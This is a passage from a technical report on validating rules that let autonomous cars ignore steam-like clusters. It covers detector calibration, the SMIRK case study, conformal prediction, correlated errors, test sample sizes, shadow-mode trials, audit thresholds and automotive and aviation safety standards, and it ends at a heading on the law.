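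These results used a separate correction for each class of object. With a single correction for all classes, the lidar detector's error on normal data was 9.9% instead of 1.9%. A correction fitted mainly to cars may therefore be wrong for rarer classes.

The study doesn't test the extreme scores needed for removal. The researchers averaged the error over twelve minimum scores, from 5% to 60%, so even the strictest setting combined detections scoring just over 60% with those scoring nearly 100%. They also measured how often a reported object was real, whereas a removal rule depends on how often a cluster labelled as steam was solid.

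Other detectors are better calibrated in bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that YOLO, a family of fast image detectors, had calibration errors of no more than 3 percentage points in every condition tested. DETR, a detector with a different architecture, had the largest errors. But an average error of up to 3 percentage points is too large to confirm a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 300 times smaller.

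Correcting a detector's scores also can't recover objects hidden by fog. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an earlier experiment on foggy street images in which isotonic regression improved calibration, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects. The paper also reviews an experiment in which a detector was trained on one dataset and tested on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. The score thresholds in both experiments were set on familiar data, so they couldn't guarantee how often the detector would miss objects in new conditions.

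Correcting a detector's confidence scores doesn't help with the objects it misses, because those objects have no score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that object detectors give no explicit measure of uncertainty for the areas outside their boxes. Even if a detector scores 99% of its boxes correctly, it may have missed objects in the space between them. A planner that treats the absence of a box as evidence of empty road is relying on a probability that the detector never calculated.

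### When the check for unfamiliar objects deletes a person

A classifier trained only on steam, exhaust, cars and people must divide its score among those four classes even when the object is a mattress. Designers can add an out-of-distribution detector, which flags unfamiliar inputs. The detector makes removal safer if the machine keeps flagged objects on the map, but if the machine discards them, the detector itself becomes a rule for removing obstacles.

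SMIRK, an experimental system that brakes for pedestrians, discards unfamiliar objects. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published the system's complete safety case, a structured argument with evidence that it is safe enough, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). SMIRK runs only in a simulator, on rural roads in clear daylight with at most one pedestrian, and is designed to operate with a driver present.

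When the radar finds an object that the car would reach in under four seconds, SMIRK's camera-based detector checks whether it is a pedestrian. If it detects one, a second network compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. The network learned to do this on the training images, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests that the original is unlike those images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, SMIRK rejects the detection and doesn't brake.

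The rejection is permanent, under a policy Borg and colleagues call "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". A single mistaken rejection can therefore keep the car from braking for a pedestrian throughout the encounter.

The purpose was to prevent needless emergency stops for objects such as cones and pyramids. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could do almost nothing about such a stop but could still brake for a pedestrian whom SMIRK missed. In a driverless car, nobody could brake for that pedestrian.

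The researchers tested the check on images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker and two simple shapes, none of which they had used for training.

| Test result | Detector alone | With the check | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images within 50 metres with a missed pedestrian | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | 330 (0.21%) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |

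SMIRK needed the check to meet its limit on false detections, and it then passed both requirements. But the check added 2,762 misses while removing 307 false detections, or about nine misses for every false detection removed. Roughly half of the original false detections were children whose boxes were slightly misplaced, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that braking for them would have been correct.

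The construction worker accounted for 92% of the additional misses. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the check raised this to 2,600, or nearly 4% of the images he appeared in. Misses for the businesswoman rose only from 74 to 87. The training data contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the check probably rejected the worker because of his clothes.

This problem appeared only in the large independent set of images, which had separate results for each kind of person. On the developers' own test images, which showed two more people in casual or business clothes, the check raised the number of misses within 50 metres only from 173 to 193. SMIRK also began braking on time in all 25 of the main simulated pedestrian scenarios, four of which featured the worker.

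When Borg and colleagues ran the check on the whole image, it could detect nightfall or heavy fog but not an unfamiliar shape, because the background outweighed the object. They switched to checking the area around each detection, and disabled the check for objects closer than 10 metres, where it was unreliable. A steam classifier may need both versions, one to detect unfamiliar weather and the other to detect unfamiliar objects. Either version should be used only to cancel a removal.

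### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can limit how often a classifier labels solid objects harmless, even if its scores are badly calibrated. It sets the threshold from the scores the classifier gives to objects known to be solid, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities.

Suppose a designer has 9,999 solid clusters that were not used in training. The designer runs the classifier on all of them, ranks their steam scores from highest to lowest, and lets the car ignore only clusters that score above the 50th score. A new solid cluster is equally likely to take any of the 10,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it scores high enough to be ignored is at most 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%.

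The guarantee holds only if the new cluster comes from the same mix of situations as the others. If the designer collected the others in clear weather, the guarantee does not apply in fog. It also fails if most of the 9,999 clusters are repeated frames of a few hundred parked cars, because they then represent far fewer separate cases.

Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee is an average over similar cases and doesn't apply to the object ahead. Suppose one solid object in ten is a person inside a plume. The threshold could let the car ignore 5% of those people and none of the other objects, and the average would still be 0.5%. A designer can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for people in plumes, but that requires enough examples of them.

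The guarantee also averages over the sets of clusters that the designer might have collected. The designer needs at least 3,899 clusters to meet the earlier limit of one solid object in 3,900, and with that many must set the threshold at the highest score among them. About 37% of such sets would give a threshold that lets through more than that limit, even though the average over all sets meets it. A designer who wants more confidence in the threshold actually chosen needs more data or a stricter threshold.

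### Mistakes that last from frame to frame

A rule that requires the same label in several frames can look far safer than it is. Suppose the classifier labels 0.5% of solid objects harmless in any one frame, and the car ignores a cluster only after five harmless labels in a row. If the errors were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.005 to the fifth power, or about 3 in a trillion.

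But the cause of an error, such as a plume that hides a person, usually lasts longer than one frame. If 80% of the single-frame errors persist for the same object, 0.4% of solid objects, or one in 250, pass all five frames, and waiting for 100 frames would not improve that rate. The limit of one in 3,900 allows no more than about 5% of the single-frame errors to persist.

In published results, SMIRK's detector without the check missed about 0.14% of pedestrians within 80 metres in any one image. Borg and colleagues found at least two misses in 201 of 152,395 sequences of five consecutive images. That is about 70 times as many as the 3 or so expected if misses were independent.

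A designer should therefore count errors by object as well as by frame. The count should cover the whole time the car has to decide, because a mistake that lasts ten frames may be harmless at 100 metres and fatal at 20. The classifier may stop making some errors as the car moves closer or its viewing angle changes, so the test should follow the car's real approach instead of repeating images from one spot.

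### Mistakes that two sensors share

The calculation is the same for two sensors. Suppose a camera classifier and a lidar classifier each call 0.5% of solid objects harmless, and the car ignores a cluster only if both classifiers call it harmless. If their errors are independent, the car ignores one solid object in 40,000. If the lidar classifier repeats 40% of the camera classifier's errors, the car ignores one in 500. Testing the classifiers separately cannot distinguish these two cases, because each classifier's error rate is 0.5% in either case.

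Like steam, the training data can cause such a common-cause failure, as work on radar ghosts suggests. A radar signal may bounce off a guardrail and another vehicle before it returns, making a vehicle seem to be where there is none. Alhayek and Trelsmo (2022), in *Radar Ghost Detection and Elimination*, trained classifiers to recognise these ghosts in motorway traffic. The best two, a random forest and a simple neural network, reached about 95% to 96% accuracy, precision and recall.

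That is not accurate enough to delete objects without other evidence. If the recall figure refers to real objects, the filter would delete about one real object in 20. If the figures refer to ghosts, about one in 20 of the objects it deletes would be real. Adding an object's history did not improve the results, which is consistent with ghosts and real objects each looking much the same from one moment to the next.

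Alhayek and Trelsmo labelled their training data by using lidar to decide which radar objects were real. This saves a lot of manual work, but it can pass the lidar's mistakes on to the radar classifier. If the lidar misses a real vehicle, that vehicle may be labelled a ghost, and the classifier then learns to delete the kind of object lidar tends to miss. The car would lose part of the benefit of a second sensor, even if the radar used no lidar data while driving. The risk is greatest in bad weather, when, as the researchers note, lidar works poorly.

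### Tests to ask for

A reviewer can ask for the tests below before accepting a removal threshold and again after any retraining, because a retrained network may produce different scores even with the same accuracy. The 5% figures assume that the classifier passes 0.5% of solid objects in one frame and that the limit is one in 3,900.

| Test | How to run it | Result that should prevent removal |
|---|---|---|
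| Errors at the removal threshold | Count the solid objects among all clusters that score above the threshold, separately for each type of weather and place | The overall rate is acceptable, but the rate near roadworks or in fog is not |
| Distribution of extreme scores | Plot every score above 99% on a scale that separates 99.9% from 99.99% | An unexplained gap or cluster of identical scores |
| Solid objects in steam | Record the same plume with and without a dummy inside, at several distances | The steam score hardly changes when the dummy is there |
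| Unfamiliar objects | Leave one kind of solid object out of the training data, test on it, and repeat for each kind | Objects of the missing kind score above the threshold |
| Effect of the unfamiliar-input check | List every real object that the check flags and what the machine does next | A flag causes the machine to discard an object |
| Errors over time | Follow each solid object for as long as the car has to decide | More than 5% of single-frame errors last throughout |
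| Errors shared by sensors | Test both sensors on the same objects at the same moment | The second sensor repeats more than 5% of the first one's errors |

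## How much evidence a removal rule needs before and after release

Even if a tester checks thousands of clusters that a classifier would remove and finds nothing solid, the rule may still sometimes remove something solid, because the test may have been too small to catch a rare error. The tester can calculate how high the error rate could still be.

### How many removals to check

Suppose a share p of the objects that a rule removes are solid. If the removals are independent, the chance of finding no solid object among n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np) when p is small. A bad rule can pass a test by luck, and the designer wants the chance of that to be no more than 5%. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = 2.996, so

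p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than 5% of such tests would produce no failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without that complication could still have a complication rate of 1%.

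In the earlier example, the limit for a car that could only stop or drive on was fewer than 1 solid object in 10,000 removed. Showing this takes about 30,000 correctly labelled removals with no solid object among them. If the car can also slow down, the limit is stricter, at 5.3 in a million, and showing that takes about 570,000 such removals.

A designer can also plan a test that allows one failure. The chance of finding at most one solid object is (1 + np) × e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is 4.74. The test needs about 47,000 removals for the looser threshold.

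| Solid objects the test allows | Removals needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 | Removals needed to show fewer than 5.3 in a million | Chance that a rule ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 570,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 900,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 1.2 million | 97% |

A designer might choose a longer test because a rule with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 would fail the shortest test about a quarter of the time, as the last column shows.

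The designer has to choose the row before the test starts. Suppose the designer plans 30,000 removals with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 47,000 removals. A rule exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* warns against such extensions and describes an alternative, Wald's sequential test, which lets the tester continue after a failure.

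Wald's test compares how well two failure rates explain the results so far. Suppose the designer compares the limit of 1 in 10,000 with a rate one quarter of that, and accepts a 5% chance of passing a rule at the limit and a 20% chance of failing one at the better rate. The rule passes after about 37,000 clean removals, and each failure adds about 18,500 to that number. It fails if, for example, two of the first 16,000 removals turn out to be solid objects. Passing takes more than 30,000 removals even without a failure, but one failure no longer means starting again.

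### What counts as one trial

A test of a removal rule should count each object once, however many video frames it appears in. If each cluster stays in view for three seconds and the sensor records ten frames a second, 30,000 frames cover only 1,000 objects. Finding no solid objects among them shows only that fewer than 3 in 1,000 removed objects are solid. A solid object should count as a failure if the rule would have removed it for long enough to matter.

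Results from separate objects may also not be independent. A thousand cars may pass the same steaming manhole, or a whole test may take place in one mild winter. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculate that when an assessor is not certain the results are independent, confidence in the worst case rises at first as clean results accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run may only mean that conditions have stayed easy. A designer should therefore spread the test over many places, seasons and kinds of weather, and report how many of each it covers.

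A software update may restart the count because it can introduce new faults, as one did with Waymo's school-bus fault. Salako and Muhammad apply their results only between significant updates. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) offers a way to carry some evidence over to a new version, but the assessor must first justify a belief about how the new failure rate compares with the old one.

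Even when the software stays the same, old evidence is worth much less in new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven through autumn and winter without a failure and now faces spring and summer. They assume 90% confidence that the new season is no more dangerous. Under that assumption, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping. Summer tests of a steam rule would not replace winter tests in this way, because there is more steam in winter and no reason to think the risk is lower.

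Saved sensor data can reduce the work of starting over with a new classifier. Engineers can run the new version on the old recordings and keep the existing labels, because the recorded objects have not changed. They then need to label only the objects that the new version removes and the old one kept. This works only if nobody has used those recordings to train or tune the new version.

### Running the rule silently

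The safest way to collect removals from real roads is silent running, or shadow mode. The rule runs on the car and logs what it would have removed, but the car follows the conservative plan, so a wrong removal cannot cause a collision. Engineers interviewed for *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023) described running a "shadowing function" this way and comparing its decisions with those of the active system.

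The Chinese carmaker Li Auto first tested a learned emergency-braking system in silent running for 10 million kilometres, with its braking switched off (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*). Staff reviewed every occasion on which the system would have braked, and a second team checked their verdicts. Justified activations outnumbered false ones by more than 100 to 1. The company then switched on the braking, and the fleet covered more than a billion kilometres in six months. Wang and colleagues report 35% more distance between accidents than with the older rule-based system, but they don't report the number of accidents, so readers can't judge how much of the gain could be chance.

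Li Auto reviewed only the moments when the system wanted to brake, so the review measured needless braking but not missed hazards. Reviewing every removal in the same way would measure a removal rule's dangerous error, which is discarding a real obstacle. None of the 2025 and 2026 work described here reports what share of objects removed on real roads turned out to be solid, though other studies or unpublished company data may include this figure. The closest measurement is the older simulator test of SMIRK, whose check for unfamiliar objects discarded thousands of correct pedestrian detections.

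Silent running can reveal faults that earlier tests miss. In experiments with AI-controlled robots and similar agents, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) found that isolated tests caught 60% of the faults introduced by upgrades and silent running caught the other 40%. Unstable retrying never appeared in the isolated tests because this kind of fault depended on live timing.

During silent running, a car that stops 30 metres short of a plume records nothing about what the rule would do at 10 metres. After release, the rule will run at distances and speeds that the trial rarely covered. A driverless car also keeps making the needless stops that the rule is supposed to prevent until the trial ends. With 100 cars that each meet ten suitable clusters a day, the trial would take a month to collect 30,000 removals and 19 months to collect 570,000. If most of the clusters are winter steam, collecting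 the larger number could take several winters.

### Finding out what was really there

Running the rule silently in cars with human drivers avoids the extra stops, and the drivers also supply some of the labels. If a driver goes through a cluster at normal speed and hits nothing, the space was empty. But drivers avoid clusters that look solid to them, so these labels come mostly from the easy cases. If drivers go through 29,000 clusters and steer around 1,000, the designer still has to find out what those 1,000 were, because they could include nearly all the solid objects.

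Drivers' complaints are not enough evidence for a removal rule. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that test drivers readily notice false detections, because the car often stops or swerves for something that isn't there. They notice a missed object only if the car comes close to hitting it.

For the remaining clusters, reviewers need evidence that the classifier did not have, such as a view of the same place after the steam has cleared or a recording from another car. Labeling whether something solid was there is easier than judging whether braking was necessary, because the presence of a solid object usually doesn't depend on what the car did next. However, a person may walk out of the plume because the car has stopped, so reviewers should check the recording from before the stop.

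At two minutes each, reviewing 30,000 removals takes 1,000 hours, and reviewing 570,000 takes 19,000 hours, or about eleven people working for a year. Once the rule is in use, a company will probably have to audit a random sample instead of reviewing every removal. The sample must come from all removals, not just those that an alarm has flagged. If a fleet makes a million removals a month and auditors find no solid objects in a sample of 3,000, the fleet could still have made as many as 1,000 false removals that month.

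A designer can sample more of the riskier cases. If 5% of removals happen near roadworks, a simple random sample of 30,000 removals contains about 1,500 of them, and finding no errors in those limits the error rate near roadworks only to 20 in 10,000. Taking half the sample from roadworks lowers that limit to 2 in 10,000. The designer must then weight each group by its real share of removals when estimating the overall error rate.

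Labelling mistakes weaken all these figures. If reviewers recognise only a share s of the solid objects, a clean sample of n removals limits the rate to 3/(s × n) instead of 3/n. The test needs 30,000 removals if reviewers recognise every solid object, about 33,000 if they recognise 90%, and 300,000 if they recognise only 10%, which is plausible for people hidden in steam. Mixing in recordings of known solid objects, as suggested earlier for checking remote staff, also gives an estimate of s.

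Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and call a harmless object solid. If they do this for one harmless object in 10,000, a flawless rule will have about three apparent failures in 30,000 removals and only a 5% chance of having none. Rechecking only the "solid" labels favours the rule, because every correction removes an apparent failure. The review of 163 possible misses by the Perception Simplex detector faced this difficulty. A fairer method is to have a second reviewer check both kinds of label without knowing what the first one decided. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that their calculations assume correct labels.

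### Replays, staged tests and deliberate faults

Engineers can check whether a removal mattered on a recorded trip by putting the deleted object back into the planner's input and running the planner again. If the path and speed stay the same, the removal made no difference on that trip. If the car would have braked, reviewers should label that object first.

A replay becomes less reliable once the simulated car leaves its recorded path. Li Auto's simulator, for example, moves other road users as they moved in the recording, so a driver behind does not react when the simulated car brakes. A replay also can't show an object the sensors never recorded.

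Solid objects are rare among the clusters that look like steam, so road data contain few cases in which the rule could wrongly remove one. Staged tests supply these cases, with a dummy in a plume or a pole in blown dust. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* describes how to combine such tests with road data. The designer separately estimates how often the dangerous situation occurs and how often the system fails in it, then multiplies the two. If each estimate holds with 97.5% confidence, the product holds with at least 95% confidence.

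Suppose road data show with 97.5% confidence that no more than 2% of clusters are solid. The rule can then be allowed to call at most about one solid object in 200 harmless under the looser threshold, or one in 3,900 under the stricter one. Showing this takes about 750 staged trials without a failure for the looser threshold or 14,400 for the stricter one, far fewer than 30,000 or 570,000 removals. These smaller numbers are enough only if the staged objects resemble the solid objects that cars meet, so repeating a test 750 times with one dummy in one jacket would not justify the claim.

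Simulation can provide many more trials, but an overall miss rate may hide the situations in which the system does badly. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) reports simulations of a backup braking system that waits for several consecutive scans to agree. The system failed to brake in 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions (0.05%) when the vehicle ahead braked, and in 8,387 of 34,663 (24%) when something crossed the car's path. Pooling the two would give a miss rate of about 5%, which describes neither situation. The simulations also included only 18 cases in which the car should not have braked. The system braked in four of them, so the true rate of needless braking in such cases could be anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

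Engineers can also inject a fault by deleting a real object, then observe how the rest of the system responds. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes highway tests in which the vehicle ahead temporarily disappeared from a car's perception. Disappearances of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average and led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The collisions happened after the vehicle ahead had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object, much as Uber's software did in Tempe.

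Such a test measures the consequences of a false removal but not how often one occurs. It is still useful before release because it shows whether the safety layer catches the error and how long a removal can last before it becomes dangerous. A rule that switches on and off rapidly may need a limit on how long each removal lasts as well as on its error rate.

### Release in stages

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a common order for releasing learned controllers: tests on recorded data, simulation, replay, silent running, limited release, and full release. Full release comes only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the switch back to the old system. For a steam rule, the limited release might cover streets with a 30 km/h speed limit, in dry weather, away from roadworks, and only where the lidar measures the road behind the plume. At first the rule might only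 let the car slow down instead of stopping.

The first stage of the release should also be small. If the designer considered every error rate equally likely before the test, then after n clean removals the chance of at least one false removal in the next m is about m/(n + m). After 30,000 clean removals, it is 9% for the next 3,000 and 50% for the next 30,000. In a fleet that makes a million removals a year, a rule that just meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 would remove 100 solid objects a year. The safety layer might catch many of these, but the designer should calculate the yearly total before expanding the release. Each new set of conditions needs its own evidence, because results from dry streets are weak evidence of how the rule will perform in fog.

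The car should log every removal with the raw sensor data, the classifier's score, the software version, the weather and the location. The log must also distinguish false removals from needless stops. Salako and Muhammad show why with an example of a safety monitor that fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. If the assessor knows whether the failure was a missed hazard or a false alarm, restoring confidence takes roughly a thousand times more failure-free operation than a calculation that ignores the difference would suggest, so the less detailed record makes the software look safer than the evidence supports.

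Collisions are too rare to serve as the main warning. If one false removal in 100 led to a collision, a rule at the limit would cause one collision per million removals. Disagreement between sensors gives an earlier signal. The test car in *Connected Dependability Cage* records the scene when its camera and lidar models conflict, so engineers can use the recording for retraining. The audit is still needed when sensors rarely disagree, because they can share errors.

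Suppose silent running produced ten disagreements per 5,000 removals, and the fleet makes 5,000 removals a week. If the company suspends the rule whenever a week brings 20 or more disagreements, chance alone will cause a suspension about once in five and a half years. If the underlying rate doubles, the company will suspend the rule within two weeks on average. If the rate rises by half, the average wait is eight weeks. These figures assume that disagreements are independent, but one cold week could produce many at once, so the company may need separate limits for different weather.

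The company should fix these limits before release. Once the rule has reduced needless stops, managers will have a reason to explain away the first bad result. The limits might look like this:

| Signal | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors confirm that the rule removed something solid | One case | Withdraw the rule from every car until engineers find the cause |
| The car brakes hard for an object that the rule had removed | One case | Suspend the rule in those conditions until reviewers label the object |
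| Sensors disagree about removed objects | 20 in 5,000 removals | Suspend the rule in the affected conditions |
| Reviewers miss known solid objects mixed into the audit | More than 10% | Stop expanding the release and repeat the recent audits |
| Engineers change the classifier, the sensors or the tracking | Any change that could alter a removal | Return to silent running |

The company should withdraw the rule after one confirmed error, even though a rule exactly at the limit would produce one in every 10,000 removals on average. The error may have a cause that will recur, and while engineers look for it, the only consequence is that the fleet goes back to stopping for steam. The company should rehearse the withdrawal before release. A car already inside a plume when the rule switches off should finish driving through if the way is clear, because braking there could leave it stationary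 where the driver behind cannot see it.

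## What safety standards ask of a removal function

Before a company releases a removal rule, an independent assessor usually compares the design with published standards. Most of these are voluntary, although in some countries a regulator must also approve the vehicle. The standards described here set requirements for any component that can disable a protective function. These requirements apply to a removal rule, even though none of the standards specifically addresses ignoring steam.

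### Rating the error

ISO 26262 (2018), the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers give each hazard three ratings:

- Severity runs up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure measures how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. It runs up to E4, for situations that occur on almost every trip.
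- Controllability measures whether the people involved could still avoid the harm. At C1 at least 99% of them could, and at C3 fewer than 90% could.

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, the strictest. If every rating is at least 1, the level can also be found by adding them. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. For lower totals, the company's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough. The ratings that follow are illustrative, and a real team would need to justify each one.

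| Error | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless car removes a pedestrian at 50 km/h | S3 | E4 | C3 | D |
| A car with an attentive driver does the same | S3 | E4 | C1 | B |
| Either car brakes hard for nothing on a fast road | S3 | E4 | C2 | C |
| A driverless car removes a pedestrian, but the team counts only people standing in steam | S3 | E1 | C3 | A |

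When there is a driver, a needless stop gets the higher rating because it is harder for the driver to control. SMIRK's developers reasoned the same way. A needless stop gets the lower rating when there is no driver, so a company that moves a filter from a driver-assistance product into a robotaxi has to rate the filter again. The Tempe crash is also a reason to doubt a C1 rating when the driver's only task is to watch.

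The exposure rating should count anyone in the car's path, not only people standing in steam, because a software fault could make the filter remove people on clear streets too. ISO 26262 warns against dividing situations so finely that the required safety level falls. A team could justify a lower exposure rating if a separate, simple component restricted the filter to areas near a few mapped manholes.

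### Why the filter takes the rating of what it can defeat

ISO 26262 assigns a safety integrity level (ASIL) to a requirement, and every component that could cause a violation of it must meet that level. Suppose the requirement that a car brake before it hits a person is rated ASIL D. If a filter deletes lidar points before the emergency braking system reads them, the filter must meet ASIL D, even if its developers added it only to make the ride smoother.

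The filter's rating therefore depends on where its output goes. If it edits only the main planner's object list, and an ASIL D safety layer reads the unfiltered points, the filter may need only a QM rating. The company must then show freedom from interference, meaning that no failure in the filter can spread to the safety layer and violate the safety requirement. This includes failures that don't involve driving data. For example, a filter that overloads a shared processor could delay the brakes without removing any objects.

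Freedom from interference would be hard to show for Perception Simplex as published, because the main software can disable the safety layer by keeping a person on its object list with a low score.

A team can also split a requirement between two parts, which ISO 26262 calls decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two at ASIL B, or one at C and one at A, or one at D and one at QM. Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be independent.

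For a removal rule, this means either part alone must be able to keep the obstacle on the map. A camera classifier and a lidar check could share the requirement if the car ignored a cluster only when both classified it as harmless. Averaging their scores for harmlessness would not qualify, because a very high camera score could outweigh a low lidar score.

Independence also excludes common-cause failures, so it is stricter than freedom from interference. Two classifiers trained on the same recordings may fail together without exchanging any data. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal et al.) does not exclude shared causes in its definition of independence, so that definition is closer to what ISO 26262 calls freedom from interference. An assessor would probably not accept the lane and obstacle outputs of TransFuser++ as independent, because they share an encoder.

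### When nothing has malfunctioned

A steam classifier that runs as designed can still mistake a person for steam. ISO 26262 does not cover this error, and its numerical targets apply only to random hardware failures. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. If a car removed ten supposed plumes in a 15-hour day and 1 in 10,000 of them were solid objects, it would make a false removal about once in 15,000 hours, which is more than 6,000 times the ASIL D limit. Many of those errors would not end in a collision, but a threshold of 1 in 10,000 is still loose by the standards of automotive hardware.

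ISO 21448 (2022) covers functional insufficiencies, the term NHTSA used in its July 2026 letter about emergency scenes. The team looks for triggering conditions, the circumstances that turn an insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. It then changes the design, restricts where the car may use the function, or shows by testing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The team sets its own acceptance criterion and has to defend it. The standard does not assign ASILs.

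The insufficiency can lie in the system's performance or in its specification. If a dense plume hides a person, the problem is performance, and a better sensor might help. The specification is insufficient if its rule allows the car to drive through any cloud that isn't solid, since that would include smoke from a burning building, as in the Zoox incident.

The team must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers are unlikely to imagine every kind of steam cloud, which is a reason to test a steam rule in several cities before release without letting it change the machine's plan.

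ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. In practice, it mainly adds requirements and checks for the training and test data, which it treats as something engineers design. For a steam classifier, one requirement might be that the data include people in work clothes at several distances inside real plumes. SMIRK's data, which lacked work clothes, would have failed this requirement before training began. ISO/PAS 8800 does not set a maximum error rate for a classifier.

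UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, lists many topics that a company's safety case must address but lets the company choose the tests and limits. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims. If the claim is that the rule almost never removes anything solid, the indicator could be the number of solid objects that auditors find among its removals. If that number exceeds the limit, the claim no longer holds, even if nobody has been hurt.

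### Whether the standards prohibit learned output in a safety layer

Bansal and colleagues write in *Synergistic Simplex* that safety certification standards "prohibit" a safety layer from using unverifiable information from machine learning. They cite ISO 26262 and DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, without naming a clause in either. Elsewhere in the paper they say that such use is "typically prohibited" and that designers have traditionally avoided it.

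Neither standard explicitly bans machine learning, and DO-178C allows an applicant to propose alternative methods. The difficulty is the evidence they require. Engineers must trace the software to written requirements and show that their tests have exercised its code. Even a hand-written program would not pass at the highest levels without verification. A neural network runs nearly all of its code on almost any image, so code coverage is easy to achieve but gives almost no information about how the network will label the next plume.

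IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard that ISO 26262 developed from, comes closer to a ban. The software part of its 2010 edition lists artificial intelligence for fault correction as "not recommended" at the top three of its four integrity levels. A company may still use the technique at those levels if it records its reasons and the assessor agrees. The entry is also about correcting faults, which is a different task from recognising steam.

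ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a companion document that gives guidance on AI and functional safety, sorts uses of AI by how much they can influence a safety function. A classifier that makes decisions inside the safety layer belongs to the most demanding group. A classifier outside that layer belongs to a middle group if it can still affect the layer indirectly, and to the least demanding group if it cannot affect it at all. A company could therefore move the same steam classifier from one group to another by changing which components read its output.

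The claim in *Synergistic Simplex* is best read as a description of practice. The standards do not rule out a learned component in a safety layer, but no established method produces the evidence they require at the highest levels.

### Muting, the oldest accepted override policy

Factories have long used muting to let a pallet through a light curtain without stopping the machine. IEC 61496 covers the protective devices, and IEC 62046 covers their use. ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of control systems, requires that muting not reduce the level of safety that the protective function requires. By the same principle, a steam filter must have the same safety rating as the braking it can defeat.

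The table compares the main conditions for muting with what a learned steam classifier could achieve.

| Condition | How a pallet line meets it | Can a steam classifier meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| At least two independent signals start the muting | Two separate sensors detect the pallet | Only with a second signal that the plume does not mislead, such as lidar returns from the road behind |
| The signals arrive in the right order and at the right time | The conveyor moves the pallet past the sensors at a known speed | Partly, because steam has no fixed sequence but the rule can reject labels that flicker |
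| Muting cannot start after the curtain has tripped | The pallet reaches the muting sensors first | No, because the classifier judges something the car has already detected |
| Something else protects people during muting | The pallet fills the opening | Not by itself, although low speed and a separate check can help |
| A person cannot easily trigger it | Engineers place the sensors so that a person is unlikely to activate both | No, if a person inside the plume gets the same label as an empty one |
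| Protection returns automatically | Muting ends when the pallet has passed or time runs out | Yes, with a limit on time and distance |
| The muting parts are as dependable as the curtain | Engineers use components with a suitable safety rating | Not by any established method |

The timing rule shows how the two situations differ. In a factory, the pallet is expected before it reaches the curtain, whereas a car has to interpret a detection after it occurs. A map of steaming manholes would give the car some advance notice, but it would not show whether a person was standing over one.

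The pallet also provides much of the protection, because it leaves no room for anyone to walk through beside it. Steam does leave room, so a designer who cites muting as a precedent should be able to identify what else would stop a person from walking through.

### What aviation adds

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft, follows the same pattern as Simplex, with a monitor that can switch control from a complex function to a simpler recovery function. Engineers must develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to the level of assurance required for the hazard, but they can develop the complex function to a lower level.

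A steam classifier fits this scheme well as part of the complex function. But if it filters the monitor's inputs, it needs the same assurance as the monitor.

In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on how to assure the learned component itself. It describes "learning assurance", in which the developer defines the conditions of use, shows that the data represent them, verifies the trained model, and verifies it again once it is running on the aircraft's computer. The guidance covers only systems that assist a person or work in a team with one. A driverless car that removes an obstacle from its plan without asking anyone would correspond to EASA's next level, advanced automation. In November 2025 EASA proposed more detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation.

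### The law in late 2026

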